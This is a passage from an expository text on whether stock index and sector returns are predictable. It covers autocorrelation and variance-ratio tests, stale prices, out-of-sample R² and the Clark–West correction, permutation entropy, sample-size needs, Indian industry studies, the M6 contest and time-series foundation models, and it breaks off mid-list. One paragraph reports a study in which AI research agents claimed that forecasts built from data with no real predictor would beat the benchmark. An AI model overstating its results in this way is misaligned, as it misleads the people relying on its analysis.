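Some researchers make their errors look smaller by smoothing the prices they score the forecasts against, or by reporting only the best of many training runs. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that the two practices together could reduce the reported error from about 55 points to about 34. The best of 180 runs of their single-layer networks without LSTM memory cells had an error of 52.99, so a researcher who published only that run could have claimed to beat the no-change forecast.

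### Autocorrelation and the variance ratio

The next step is to check whether past returns help to predict later ones. The autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between returns k periods apart:

ρ(k) = Σ (r(t) − r̄)(r(t−k) − r̄) / Σ (r(t) − r̄)²

Here r̄ is the average return. Suppose ρ(1) is 0.2 and this month's return was 5 percentage points above average. The best linear forecast for next month is then 1 point above average, and such forecasts explain 0.2², or 4%, of the variance. If n returns are unrelated and volatility is constant, the standard error of an autocorrelation is about 1/√n. With 100 returns, a correlation of 0.2 is about two standard errors from zero.

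The variance ratio combines several autocorrelations in one number. It is Cochrane's measure, the variance of q-period returns divided by q, as a proportion of the one-period variance:

VR(q) = Var(q-period return) / (q × Var(one-period return))

For two periods, the variance of the sum is 2Var(r)(1 + ρ(1)), so VR(2) = 1 + ρ(1). A correlation of 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.2. For longer periods,

VR(q) = 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/q) ρ(k), with k running from 1 to q − 1

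Combining autocorrelations helps when many small ones have the same sign. Suppose the first ten autocorrelations of daily returns are all 0.02. In five years of data, each is only 0.7 standard errors from zero. Together they give a variance ratio, VR(11), of 1.2, which is two standard errors above 1.

Autocorrelations with opposite signs can cancel out in the variance ratio. If ρ(1) is 0.1 and ρ(2) is −0.2, VR(3) is exactly 1, although a forecaster using the last two returns could explain more than 5% of the variance. An analyst should therefore look at the individual autocorrelations as well as the ratio.

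Changing volatility is another problem because it can make the usual standard errors too small. Lo and MacKinlay derived standard errors that allow for it. Their companion simulation study, *The Size and Power of the Variance Ratio Test in Finite Samples* (1988), found that the variance ratio test was more reliable under changing volatility than two common alternatives, the Dickey–Fuller and Box–Pierce tests.

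Their main study used 1,216 weekly US returns from September 1962 to December 1985, measured from one Wednesday's close to the next. They tested indices of all shares, five groups of companies sorted by size, and individual shares.

| Returns tested | Weekly autocorrelation | Share of next week's variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of companies | 0.42 | 18% |
| All companies, equal weights | 0.30 | 9% |
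| Largest fifth of companies | 0.14 | 2% |
| Individual shares, on average | −0.03 | about 0.1% |

The evidence was much weaker for an index weighted by market value, in which large companies dominate, and came mostly from the first half of the period. It also weakened over longer horizons. With four-week returns, the equal-weighted index had a variance ratio of 1.15, and Lo and MacKinlay generally could not reject a random walk. Returns on the smallest companies still had an autocorrelation of 0.23.

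An index can be predictable from its past even if its individual shares are not. Suppose the movement common to all shares has an autocorrelation of 0.3 but makes up only a tenth of a typical share's variance. If the rest is noise, the share's own autocorrelation is 0.03, which is hard to detect. In a broad index, the noise of different companies mostly averages out, leaving the common movement.

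Results can also depend on the period. In the 1980s, several studies used variance ratios to argue that share prices partly reverse their gains and losses over several years. Kim, Nelson and Startz (1988), in *Mean Reversion in Stock Prices?*, found this pattern between 1926 and 1946 but not afterwards. An analyst should therefore repeat the test on each half of the data.

### Stale prices in small-company indices

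A small-company index can have a positive autocorrelation simply because some of its shares seldom trade. Suppose an index holds two equally weighted shares, and news on Monday raises the value of both companies by 2%. The first share trades that day and rises by 2%, but nobody trades the second until Tuesday. Monday's index uses the second share's old price, so the index rises by about 1% on Monday and another 1% on Tuesday.

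No investor could have profited from the apparent link between Monday's rise and Tuesday's. They would have had to buy the second share on Monday at its old price, and any seller who had seen the news would have asked for 2% more.

Lo and MacKinlay calculated how large this effect can be. Suppose that on any day a fraction s of the companies in a large, equally weighted index does not trade. If s is 10%, the index reflects 90% of a piece of news the same day, another 9% the next day and 0.9% the day after. The correlation between successive daily returns is then equal to s, or 0.1. Most of the delayed reaction falls within the same week, so the autocorrelation of weekly returns is only 0.021.

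Even if half of all shares went untraded each day, which Lo and MacKinlay considered unrealistic, stale prices would produce a weekly autocorrelation of only 0.17. About two-thirds would have to go untraded to produce the 0.30 they found. They concluded that stale prices could not be the whole explanation. Some of the autocorrelation may therefore reflect real predictability, for example if news takes time to spread to small companies.

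These calculations also show why weekly returns are safer to use than daily ones. Das and Mondal (2026), in *Examine Segment-Specific Weak-Form Efficiency in India*, used 1,239 daily returns from January 2021 to December 2025. The one-day autocorrelation was 0.130 for the BSE Smallcap index and 0.115 for the Nifty Smallcap 250, compared with 0.013 for the Sensex and 0.012 for the Nifty 50, which contain large companies.

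The small-cap figures have a standard error of roughly 0.03, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. At these values, yesterday's return explains 1.7% and 1.3% of the variance of today's. If the BSE Smallcap index rises one percentage point more than usual, the next day's forecast is only 0.13 percentage points above average, so an investor would gain only if trading costs were lower than that.

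Stale prices could account for all of this. In Lo and MacKinlay's model, a daily autocorrelation of 0.13 requires 13% of the shares to go untraded on a typical day. The model predicts an autocorrelation of 0.13², or 0.017, at two days, which is what Das and Mondal found for the BSE index. But this match is weak evidence because the standard error is 0.03. Das and Mondal did not correct for stale prices or report how often the shares traded.

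One check is to repeat the test on the market price of a frequently traded fund that tracks the index. Investors can trade the fund at that price, so the price should react to news at once even if some of the stocks the fund holds have not traded. If the fund's returns show no autocorrelation, investors could not have exploited the index's autocorrelation by trading the fund.

Das and Mondal also used a runs test, which counts how often returns switch between above and below their median. If they were random, 1,239 returns should produce about 620 runs on one side or the other. The Sensex had 573 and the BSE Smallcap 539, and all six indices in the study had significantly fewer than expected. The Sensex result seems to conflict with its autocorrelation of almost zero, possibly because a few large reversals can cancel many small continuations in a correlation, while a runs test gives every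 day the same weight. This equal weighting is also the test's weakness, because an investor's profit depends on the size of the moves.

Two studies describe small caps as speculative, but neither measured speculation. Das and Mondal infer from small caps' short-term predictability that small companies are more prone to "speculative tendencies", whereas Sen and Datta Chaudhuri called small caps speculative because they expected them to be unpredictable.

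### Forecasts of returns the model has not seen

Autocorrelations use only past returns, and a fitted relation can be a coincidence. To test other predictors, such as the dividend yield, the analyst should forecast each return from earlier data and compare the errors with those of a simple benchmark. Campbell and Thompson use the historical average as the benchmark:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − Σ (r(t) − f(t))² / Σ (r(t) − a(t))²

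Here f(t) is the model's forecast, which uses data only up to the previous month, and a(t) is the average of all returns up to that month. A positive R² means the model's squared errors were smaller than those of the historical average. In this small example, the historical average stays at 1%.

| Month | Return | Model's forecast | Squared error of the average | Squared error of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
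| 1 | 3% | 3% | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −2% | 2% | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 2% | 2% | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1% | 1% | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | | 18 | 20 |

The R² is 1 − 20/18, or −11%, so the model would have been no help to an investor. But the predictor may still contain information that estimation noise has hidden.

*Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006) proposes a correction for comparing a model's squared error with that of the benchmark, the average return. If the predictor is useless, any gap between the two forecasts is estimation noise, which on average raises the model's squared error by the square of the gap. The correction subtracts the squared gap from the model's squared error before the comparison.

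The squared gaps in the example are 4, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 6. Subtracting this sum lowers the model's total from 20 to 14, below the average's 18. To see whether this could be luck, the analyst calculates the corrected difference for each month, which gives 8, −6, 2 and 0. Their mean is 1 and its standard error is 2.9, so the t-statistic is 0.35. A test at the 5% level requires at least 1.645, so the result from these four months could easily be luck.

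Clark and West tried the correction in 48 sets of simulations in which the extra predictors were useless. With the correction, a test designed to give a false positive 10% of the time typically gave one about 8% of the time. Without it, the rate was below 1%, because estimation noise increased the larger model's forecast errors. The uncorrected test would also miss many real predictors.

A negative R² with a significant Clark–West result suggests that the predictor is related to returns, but that estimation noise reduced the model's forecast accuracy more than the relation improved it. Researchers report the two measures together, as in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*.

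R² also depends on the benchmark forecast. Some researchers compare their models with a forecast of zero because the historical average is itself a noisy estimate. If a sector's monthly returns average 1% with a standard deviation of 6%, a constant forecast of 1% has an R² of 2.7% relative to zero, even though it predicts none of the variation. For 17 US industry portfolios, *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) reports that R² was generally lower against the historical average than against zero.

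The main weakness of out-of-sample tests is that they use up data. Campbell and Thompson required at least 20 years of data before making their first forecast. With six years of data on a sector, an analyst might fit the model to three years and test it on the other three, which leaves too little for either task. The result may also depend on when the test begins, so the analyst should choose the start date before seeing any forecasts.

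### Patterns that correlations miss

A series can have no autocorrelation and still be perfectly predictable. Suppose each return r, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, determines the next by the rule 1 − 2r². A return of 0.6 leads to 0.28, then 0.84, then −0.42. A return and its negative lead to the same next value, so their contributions to the autocorrelation cancel out. All the autocorrelations are zero and every variance ratio is 1.

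Permutation entropy can reveal such a pattern. An analyst takes every set of three successive returns and notes only their order. There are six possible orders, such as lowest–middle–highest. The score uses the same formula as spectral entropy, except that p is now the share of sets with a given order:

H = −Σ p log p / log 6

If all six orders are equally common, H is 1. In the series above, returns never fall twice in a row, so one order is missing, others are unusually common, and H is 0.83.

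*Permutation approach, high frequency trading and variety of micro patterns* (2014) credits the measure to Bandt, Keller and Pompe, and argues that price changes in an efficient market should show the greatest possible variety of patterns. Analysts can also use longer sets. A set of d returns has d! possible orders, so log d! replaces log 6. But the number of orders grows fast, from 24 for four returns to 120 for five, and six years of monthly data would contain fewer than 70 sets of five.

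A score below 1 isn't enough to show that returns are predictable, because randomly shuffled returns also score below 1. Suppose steadily rising returns make up 25% of the sets and the other five orders 15% each, so that H is 0.988. Five years of daily returns average about 0.999 when shuffled, so 0.988 would be strong evidence of a pattern. Six years of monthly returns contain so few sets that they average only about 0.986 when shuffled, so 0.988 wouldn't be evidence of a pattern.

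Shuffling keeps every return but destroys the order, so it provides a benchmark. The analyst shuffles the returns, say, 1,000 times and checks whether the actual score is lower than 95% of the shuffled scores. *Clustering patterns in efficiency and the coming-of-age of the cryptocurrency market* (2019) used shuffled returns in this way for 437 cryptocurrencies and found hardly any relation between their market value and how closely they resembled random series. *Gold, currencies and market efficiency* (2015) used shuffling with a related entropy measure to correct for small samples and for the shape of the distribution. *A statistical test of market efficiency based on information theory* (2022) instead derived the distribution of an entropy-based indicator mathematically, on the grounds that statistical significance is crucial to interpreting such scores.

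Permutation entropy also gives a false sign of predictability if analysts apply it to prices. In a random walk, three successive prices rise twice a quarter of the time, fall twice a quarter of the time, and take each of the other four orders an eighth of the time, so the score is 0.967 instead of 1. *Quantifying USA tariffs effect* (2025) describes applying the measure to price series, where part of any shortfall from 1 would come from this effect.

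Even with returns, a low score may not mean that direction is predictable. Shuffling also breaks up the clusters of calm and turbulent days, so actual returns may differ from shuffled ones because of volatility. A stricter benchmark keeps the size of each return's deviation from the average and randomly flips its sign. The score also doesn't measure the size of the moves or provide a forecast.

The results can also be unstable. *On random number generators and practical market efficiency* (2023) applied tests of such patterns to companies on the US Nasdaq exchange. A small group of outliers made the whole exchange look significantly inefficient, and the results differed sharply from year to year. If an entropy test finds a pattern, the next step is to build a forecast from it and calculate the out-of-sample R².

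### How much data the tests need

Real effects are likely to be small, so most sector records are too short to reveal them. In a regression with one predictor, the t-statistic is typically about √(n × R²), where n is the number of returns. Setting it to 2, roughly the threshold for significance at the 5% level, gives

n ≈ 4/R²

Detecting an R² of 0.5% therefore takes about 4/R² months of data, which is 800 months, or 67 years. The smallest R² that six years of monthly data can reveal is about 4/72, or 5.6%. Because luck moves the t-statistic up or down by about 1, an analyst with 4/R² months of data would detect a real effect only about half the time. Detecting it four times in five would take about 8/R² months, or 1,600 months for an R² of 0.5%.

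Switching to daily data doesn't help if the predictor changes slowly. A month has about 21 trading days, so a monthly R² of 0.5% corresponds to a daily R² of about 0.024%. The analyst would need 21 times as many observations, which would still take 67 years to collect. Daily data help with patterns that last only a few days, such as the small-cap autocorrelation in India.

Testing several sectors makes false discoveries more likely. If ten independent sectors are all unpredictable, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, so that each of the ten sectors must pass at the 0.5% level. This raises the required t-statistic from about 2 to 2.8 and roughly doubles the data needed.

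| True monthly R² | Months needed for one test | Months needed when testing ten sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 800 | 1,580 |
| 1% | 400 | 790 |
| 5% | 80 | 160 |

Sector returns are correlated because all sectors move with the market. This usually brings the chance of at least one false discovery below 40%, but it also means that false discoveries tend to occur together. If three sectors pass the same test over the same years, all three results may reflect a single coincidence.

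The number of tests also multiplies when researchers try several predictors. *Are Indian Stock Returns Predictable?* (Bannigidadmath and Narayan, 2015) covers the Indian market as a whole, ten industries, ten groups of companies sorted by size and ten sorted by the ratio of accounting value to market value. Testing eight predictors on each of these 31 return series gives 248 combinations. If none of the predictors worked, about 12 combinations would still be significant at the 5% level on average.

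Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured how often such a search succeeds. Each simulated data set contained 700 months of returns and eight candidate predictors. When one predictor had a true R² of 1%, a regression test, corrected for the number of candidates, detected predictability in 56% of the samples. When none had any predictive power, the same test still reported predictability in 8% of the samples, above its nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

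Liu also gave the data to four AI agents, which chose their own models and decided whether their forecasts would beat the historical average. When the data contained no real predictor, the agents still claimed their forecasts would beat the average in 16% to 44% of samples. For three of the agents, Liu added an instruction to apply a 5% significance level and account for every model they had tried. Those agents then made false claims in 0% to 3% of samples, but they also missed more real predictors. At an R² of 1%, Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate fell from 74% to 45%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 59% to 6%.

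### What "no predictability found" means

Suppose an analyst finds an autocorrelation of 0.05 in 72 monthly returns. The estimate is far from significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.28, so the true R² could be anywhere from zero to 8%. The data can't distinguish a random walk from a sector predictable enough to earn a skilled forecaster large profits.

"No predictability found" means that the tested predictors showed no effect large enough to detect at this horizon in this period. A useful report would also include the smallest R² the test had a good chance of detecting. With one predictor and six years of monthly data, the R² must be about 11% for an 80% chance of detection.

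Comparing sectors is harder still, because both estimates are uncertain. If two sectors' returns were independent, their autocorrelations over six years would have to differ by about 0.33 for the difference to be statistically significant. Estimates of 0.15 for one sector and 0.05 for another are therefore no good evidence that the second is closer to random.

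## How much of index and sector returns has been forecast

Forecasts of the US stock market that hold up on new data usually explain between a few tenths of a percent and 2% of the variance of monthly returns. Researchers have reported higher figures for some other markets and sectors, but from much shorter records.

### The US market

In 2008 Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch compared forecasts based on predictors that earlier researchers had recommended, such as dividend yields and interest rates, with forecasts based on the historical average return. The historical average nearly always did better. They concluded that researchers had not yet found a variable with "meaningful and robust" power to forecast the market (quoted in Campbell and Thompson).

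Campbell and Thompson replied with forecasts of the S&P 500 that start as early as 1927 and end in 2005. Many predictors failed when applied mechanically. Of four ratios that compare share prices with dividends, earnings or accounting value, only the two based on earnings beat the historical average in monthly data. The Treasury bill rate and the gap between long- and short-term interest rates also beat it. A measure of consumption relative to wealth had fitted past returns very closely but did worse than the historical average out of sample.

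Campbell and Thompson argued that no sensible investor would have followed some of these forecasts. In the early 1930s, for example, earnings were very high relative to share prices, which should have been a good sign for future returns. But the coefficient estimated from the data available then was negative, so the regression predicted that shares would do worse than a safe investment. They therefore set a coefficient to zero whenever it had the wrong sign, and a forecast to zero whenever it was negative. These restrictions never made a predictor worse and almost always improved it. With them, the ten-year earnings ratio reached its monthly R² of 0.43%. Over a year, all four price ratios and three interest-rate variables had an R² of at least 2%.

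One weakness is that Campbell and Thompson took the "right" sign from the full sample, which an investor in 1930 did not have, though economic theory would often have suggested the same sign.

Newer predictors have not done much better. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) re-examined 29 variables from 26 papers published after the original study, using data up to the end of 2021. More than a third no longer had a significant relation to returns even in the data used for fitting, which included the years in which the original papers had found one. Of the rest, half performed poorly out of sample, so at most nine or ten of the 29 passed both tests. Some of the failed predictors may have fitted the original data by chance, and others may have stopped working because investors traded on them after publication.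 In either case, the R² in the original paper was a poor guide to later returns.

### Ten Indian industries

Bannigidadmath and Narayan provide the most detailed evidence on Indian sectors. They took monthly returns on 1,515 companies from July 1992 to June 2014, subtracted a safe interest rate, and sorted the companies into ten industries. They forecast returns for 132 months, starting in July 2003, and re-estimated the models every month.

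Their eight predictors were inflation, the recent variance of share returns, and six ratios involving dividends, earnings, cash flow, accounting value or share prices. Used singly, the predictors gave very different results. For oil and gas, the dividend yield had an out-of-sample R² of 2.8%, while the cash-flow ratio had one of −5.2%. A predictor that fitted the data well could still forecast poorly. The share of earnings paid out as dividends was statistically significant in the fitted data for all ten industries but was among the weakest predictors out of sample.

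Bannigidadmath and Narayan therefore also averaged the eight forecasts. Averaging cancels some of the estimation noise and means an investor doesn't need to know in advance which predictor will work. The table shows the results of this combined forecast. A Clark–West statistic above 1.28 is significant at the 10% level, the threshold they use.

| Returns forecast | Out-of-sample R² | Clark–West statistic |
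|---|---|---|
| Whole market | 4.66% | 3.08 |
| Telecommunications | 2.41% | 2.15 |
| Consumer services | 2.14% | 1.96 |
| Consumer goods | 1.67% | 1.78 |
| Health care | 1.66% | 2.43 |
| Oil and gas | 1.34% | 1.33 |
| Utilities | 1.07% | 1.26 |
| Basic materials | 0.93% | 1.32 |
| Financials | 0.60% | 1.80 |
| Industrials | −0.02% | 0.19 |
| Technology | −0.29% | −0.48 |

Seven industries pass. Utilities narrowly miss, although their R² is higher than that of basic materials or financials. If each industry were tested at the 0.5% level to allow for ten tests, the threshold would be 2.58 and no industry would pass.

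The market has a higher R² than any of its industries, as we would expect if only the movement of the market as a whole can be forecast. Suppose the market accounts for half of the variance of telecommunications returns and nobody can forecast the other half. A forecast that explains 4.66% of the market's variance then explains half as much of the industry's, or 2.3%. Bannigidadmath and Narayan tested this by forecasting each industry from the market forecast and the industry's usual sensitivity to the market. These forecasts beat the historical average significantly in nine of the ten industries. The industry's own predictors added significantly to the forecast only in health care. A low R² may therefore mean only that much of an industry's movement is independent of the market.

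The market's R² of 4.66% is close to the level that Campbell and Thompson thought too profitable to believe, and the historical average may have been an easy benchmark to beat. The published success ratios imply that it correctly predicted whether the market would beat the safe rate in only 52 of the 132 months, or 39%. The combined forecast was right in 68 months, or 52%, whereas an R² of 4.66% would normally go with about 57%. The historical average may have been too low during the boom that followed the 1990s because it included weak returns from that decade. A higher forecast would then have had smaller errors even without any ability to time the market.

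Bannigidadmath and Narayan also report statistically significant profits from every forecast. For one type of investor, the combined forecast for technology shares earned 2.15% a month, with a t-statistic of 63. Over 132 months, that implies a monthly standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. Technology shares had a monthly standard deviation of 13.8%, so nobody could have earned that much from trading them with so little variation. The profits were probably calculated from the forecast returns instead of the actual ones, in which case they are not evidence of predictability.

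### Can 132 months rank sectors?

Dividing each R² by its Clark–West statistic gives a rough standard error, which is slightly too small because the statistic's numerator also includes the correction for estimation noise. The standard error is 1.1 percentage points for telecommunications and 0.3 for financials. Their R² values differ by 1.8 points, at most about one and a half standard errors if the estimates are independent.

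The ten R² values have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, and a typical standard error is about 0.8, so the table as a whole would look much the same if all ten industries were equally predictable. But because the industries move together, chance alone should produce a somewhat smaller spread than the standard error suggests, so some of the differences may be real.

The record is also effectively shorter than 132 months, because more than half of the test depends on how the forecasts did in a single crisis. Bannigidadmath and Narayan split the test period into a recession, from February 2007 to June 2009, and the remaining months of expansion. The market's R² was 3.24% in the recession and 6.25% in the expansion. The overall R² of 4.66% is an average of the two, weighted by the squared errors of the historical average in each period, so the 29 recession months must have contained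 about 53% of the total squared error.

Whether returns were more predictable in the expansion or the recession depended on how the companies were grouped. The industries had an average R² of 1.72% in the expansion and 0.32% in the recession. When Bannigidadmath and Narayan sorted the same companies by size or by the ratio of accounting value to market value, the average R² was almost twice as high in the recession as in the expansion. The results also depended on when the test began. Across the 30 groups of companies and eight predictors, 89 of 240 combinations passed at least four of six accuracy criteria when the test began in July 2003, but only 60 did when it began in September 2005.

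The results by company size give some support to the belief that small companies are harder to forecast. The largest tenth of companies had an R² of 2.29% and the smallest tenth had 0.04%, a gap of about two standard errors. But R² did not rise steadily with size. It was 0.92% for the second-smallest group and 0.25% for the fourth-largest. The largest tenth also presumably makes up most of the market's value, yet its R² was only half the market's. In weekly US data, Lo and MacKinlay found the opposite pattern, with small companies much more predictable from their own past returns.

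One possible reason some industries' returns are easier to forecast is that news reaches their companies more slowly. Investors may pay less attention to small industries, or to industries made up of many small firms. According to Bannigidadmath and Narayan, David Rapach and co-authors found that industry size and concentration helped to explain differences in predictability among US industries. Among the ten Indian industries, smaller ones did have a higher R². Size accounted for 40% of the variation in R², and concentration for 0.3%. With only ten industries, and each R² so uncertain, the result for size could easily change in another period.

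### An open contest

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of an open contest, where researchers can't hide failed entries as they can when choosing which models to publish. The contest ran live for almost a year from March 2022. Teams forecast the returns of 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds over twelve successive four-week periods, and 163 took part from the beginning.

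For each asset, a team stated the probability that its return would fall in each fifth of the 100 returns, ranked from lowest to highest. To score the forecast, the organisers computed running totals of the probabilities from the bottom fifth upwards, did the same for the outcome, and averaged the squared differences between the two sets of totals. Lower scores are better. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20%. It scored 0.24 when an asset landed in the top or bottom fifth, 0.12 in the second or fourth, and 0.08 in the middle, so its average across the 100 assets was always 0.16.

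Over the whole contest, only 38 teams (23.3%) beat the benchmark, a forecast that requires no information. Three teams beat it in all twelve periods. The median team scored 0.162, slightly worse than the benchmark.

The teams also invested in the same assets, and 28.8% earned a better return for the risk they took than a portfolio split equally among them. Eleven teams, or 6.7%, beat both the forecasting and investment benchmarks. This is the share expected if success in forecasting and investing were unrelated (23.3% of 28.8%). The forecasts of those eleven teams were at most 2.2% more accurate than the benchmark.

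A team could improve its score by this much without any idea which assets would go up. Suppose half the assets are volatile, with chances of 30%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 30% of landing in each fifth of the ranking, from bottom to top. The other half are calm, with chances of 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10%. A team that knows these probabilities scores 0.183 on the volatile assets and 0.127 on the calm ones. The average is 0.155, which is 3.1% better than the benchmark. But the probabilities are the same for gains and losses, so an investor can't use them to choose what to buy.

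The gains seem to have come from this source. *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (2024) found that forecasts beat the benchmark because individual stocks landed in the top and bottom fifths more often than funds did, with only a minor tilt towards either end. The best teams knew how much the assets would move but very little about the direction. The paper calls this kind of forecasting success "largely non-actionable".

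### Neural networks and very large models

In 2020 Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu compared machine-learning methods for forecasting monthly returns on individual US shares. Neural networks did best, with more than twice the out-of-sample R² of leading regression methods. Döbelt (2026) notes in *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* that the economic gains were largest for shares that traders find hard to exploit. Competition should leave the most predictability in these shares.

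Researchers have argued about how large a model should be when forecasting the market as a whole. In 2024 Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou used random-feature models to decide when to hold shares. According to Laguerre, their strategy's average return rose with the number of random features, even when the features far outnumbered the months of training data. This result seemed to contradict the usual advice to keep forecasting models small.

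Stefan Nagel replied in 2025 that the success had a simpler cause. With a short training window, such a model's forecast is a weighted average of recent returns. The model gives the most weight to months when the predictors were most similar to today's, and these are mostly the latest months because predictors change slowly. It therefore buys after the market has risen, a strategy called momentum, which happened to work well in the historical data. If Nagel is right, the model would have made the same trades in a market where returns tend to reverse, and would have lost money.

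According to Chen and colleagues, the best machine-learning models reach a monthly R² of only 1–2% for the market. Guo and colleagues fitted random-feature models, which did not beat the historical average. Laguerre observes that R² for returns rarely exceeds 5%.

### General-purpose time-series models

The newest forecasting methods are time-series foundation models, which developers train on large datasets from many fields, such as energy use, weather and sales, so that they can forecast series they have never seen. In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) tested them on 34 years of daily stock returns from 94 countries and regions. The table gives the US out-of-sample R² for one of these models, Chronos, and for CatBoost, a conventional method that combines many decision trees.

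| Past returns given to the model | CatBoost | Chronos as released | Chronos adapted to financial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | −0.25% | −46.86% | −17.02% |
| 252 days | −0.03% | −2.49% | −1.85% |
| 512 days | −0.03% | −1.37% | −1.89% |

Chronos did worst with the shortest history, probably because it extrapolated from a few days of noise. When Rahimikia and colleagues trained the same type of model from scratch on financial data alone, it avoided the very large errors and predicted the direction correctly 51.4% of the time, about as often as CatBoost.

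Even with an R² near zero, a forecaster can make money before trading costs by trading many shares. Rahimikia and colleagues bought the shares with the highest forecasts each day and sold short those with the lowest. Movements of the whole market mostly cancel in such a portfolio, and the noise of individual companies averages out. Before costs, CatBoost's portfolio earned 47% a year with a 512-day history. But it traded every day, and a daily cost of 0.2% of the portfolio's value adds up to about 50% a year. In the scenario with costs of 0.4%, every model for which the study reports costs did worse than a safe investment. An index forecaster cannot use this approach, because there is only one index to bet on each day.

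In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026) reached a slightly more favourable conclusion for individual US companies. Some models beat the random walk, most clearly for Google and Amazon, but the improvements were small and only a minority were statistically significant.

The most careful test on indices so far is *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026). It covers futures on the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100, which follow those indices closely and trade almost around the clock. Upadhyay wrote the analysis plan before opening the test data, which ran from January 2025 to spring 2026, and opened it only once. Five models forecast returns over 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes in both markets, using four versions of the input data. None of the 160 combinations beat the no-change forecast,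 and the best had errors 0.7% larger. A further 120 combinations failed on data from September and October 2026.

Upadhyay tested how the models respond to noise by giving them real price moves with randomly chosen signs. The models predicted moves about as large as they did for the real data.

Comparing the ranking of one day's forecasts with the ranking of the returns that followed can make forecasts look skilful when they are not, because the comparison uses hindsight. If the price at 11 o'clock turns out to be the lowest of the day, it must have risen afterwards, but nobody knew at 11 o'clock that it was the lowest. On this measure, a model called Kronos had an average correlation of 0.19 at 30 minutes, although its typical error was 72% larger than that of the no-change forecast. A rule that always expects the price to return to its recent average scored 0.35 on the Nasdaq data, and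 0.30 even on a simulated random walk.

Upadhyay also planted a signal in the data to measure what the test could have missed. When each one-minute move had an 80% chance of repeating the direction of the last, the models recovered part of the signal over 5 minutes but did worse than a forecast of no change over 30. When the chance was below about 60%, even a forecaster who knew the rule rarely passed the test. The results therefore rule out strong patterns that these models could recognise, but not weak ones. They fit the finding of Aït-Sahalia and colleagues that predictability from trades and quotes disappears within about three minutes.

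### Predictability that comes and goes

An average R² over many years can hide periods when forecasts worked well and others when they failed. Döbelt trained networks with memory cells to predict which S&P 500 companies would do better than the median company the next day. He trained each network on three years of data and tested its trades over the following year. The 27 test years ended in 2024. Profits were large in the late 1990s, but no year after 2008 came close to matching them, with the partial exception of 2020.

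Döbelt traced the signal to two patterns that investors have known about since the 1990s. Individual shares tend to reverse part of their latest move, while industries that have done well tend to keep doing well. Competition probably explains much of the decline, since both patterns are easy to trade on once people know them. Sector forecasters can also test the industry pattern, though it concerns which industries will do better than others, not whether a sector index will rise.

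Leland Farmer, Lawrence Schmidt and Allan Timmermann proposed in 2023 that US market returns are predictable only in short "pockets", separated by long unpredictable stretches. If forecasters could recognise a pocket while it lasted, a low average R² would understate how well they could forecast during it. But a later replication reported that the original study's code had estimated the forecasting relation using data from after each forecast date. Correcting the error removed most of the evidence that anyone could have exploited the pockets at the time.

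Daily forecasts in Upadhyay's study show how hard it is to recognise a pocket. Kronos's forecasts for the Nasdaq-100 had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the next day's return in 2023 and 2024, and a statistically significant 0.12 over the next 349 trading days. Trading on their direction over those 349 days would have earned $4,682 per contract, compared with $13,587 for holding the contract throughout. Over the following 119 days, the correlation was −0.01. For the S&P 500, the correlation was weak at first, at 0.03, and later rose to 0.23. Upadhyay does not count the later S&P result as a success because it was one of four results examined after the main test had failed.

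## News and pricing error as two sources of randomness

Even good forecasts leave about 98% of the variance of monthly market returns unexplained. The unexplained movement has two sources, news and pricing error. Suppose a company's shares trade at 100 when a competitor goes bankrupt, which makes the company worth 105. The price rises to 105 and stays there. A week later, a pension fund that needs cash sells a large block of shares and pushes the price down to 102, although nothing about the business has changed. Other investors notice the bargain and buy until the price is back at 105.

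Nobody could have forecast the bankruptcy or the sale from public information. The bankruptcy was news, a permanent shock that gave no reason to expect another move. The sale, however, caused a pricing error, a temporary gap between price and value, and anyone who recognised it could have forecast a gain of about 3%. Pricing errors therefore add to volatility but create some predictability. If two sectors are equally volatile, the one with more pricing error should in principle be easier to forecast.

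### Black's theory of noise

Finance writers still call pricing errors "noise", the name Black (1986) gave them in *Noise*. Black describes noise traders as people who trade on noise "as if it were information", for instance on a tip that the price already reflects. As a group, they usually lose money to better-informed traders. But without them, hardly anyone would trade individual shares, because an informed trader who knows that the other side is also informed has good reason to refuse the trade.

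Noise traders also push prices away from value, and their errors accumulate. Informed traders push back harder as the gap grows, but they don't close it at once, because a larger position carries more risk and they can never be sure that the price doesn't already reflect what they know. Black thought that the return to value is often too gradual to notice, and suggested calling a market efficient if the price is between half and twice the value. By that standard, an index at 10,000 points could have a true value anywhere between 5,000 and 20,000. Black believed that at least 90% of markets meet this standard at least 90% of the time.

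If news and pricing errors are independent and contribute equally to daily price moves, the variance of daily changes in price is twice that of daily changes in underlying value. Over several years the ratio falls well below two, because pricing errors reverse while the effects of news accumulate. Black admitted he could not think of a conventional test to distinguish his views from those of others.

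### Separating lasting moves from fading ones

Nobody can observe value directly, so Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, used the level at which a price settles after a shock. They took daily data from 1960 to 2015 on all common stocks listed on three US exchanges, about 4,400 a year on average, and analysed each stock separately in each year:

1. They recorded the market's return, the stock's return and its order flow, which is the value of purchases minus sales. As an approximation, they counted the whole day's trading as purchases if the stock rose and as sales if it fell.
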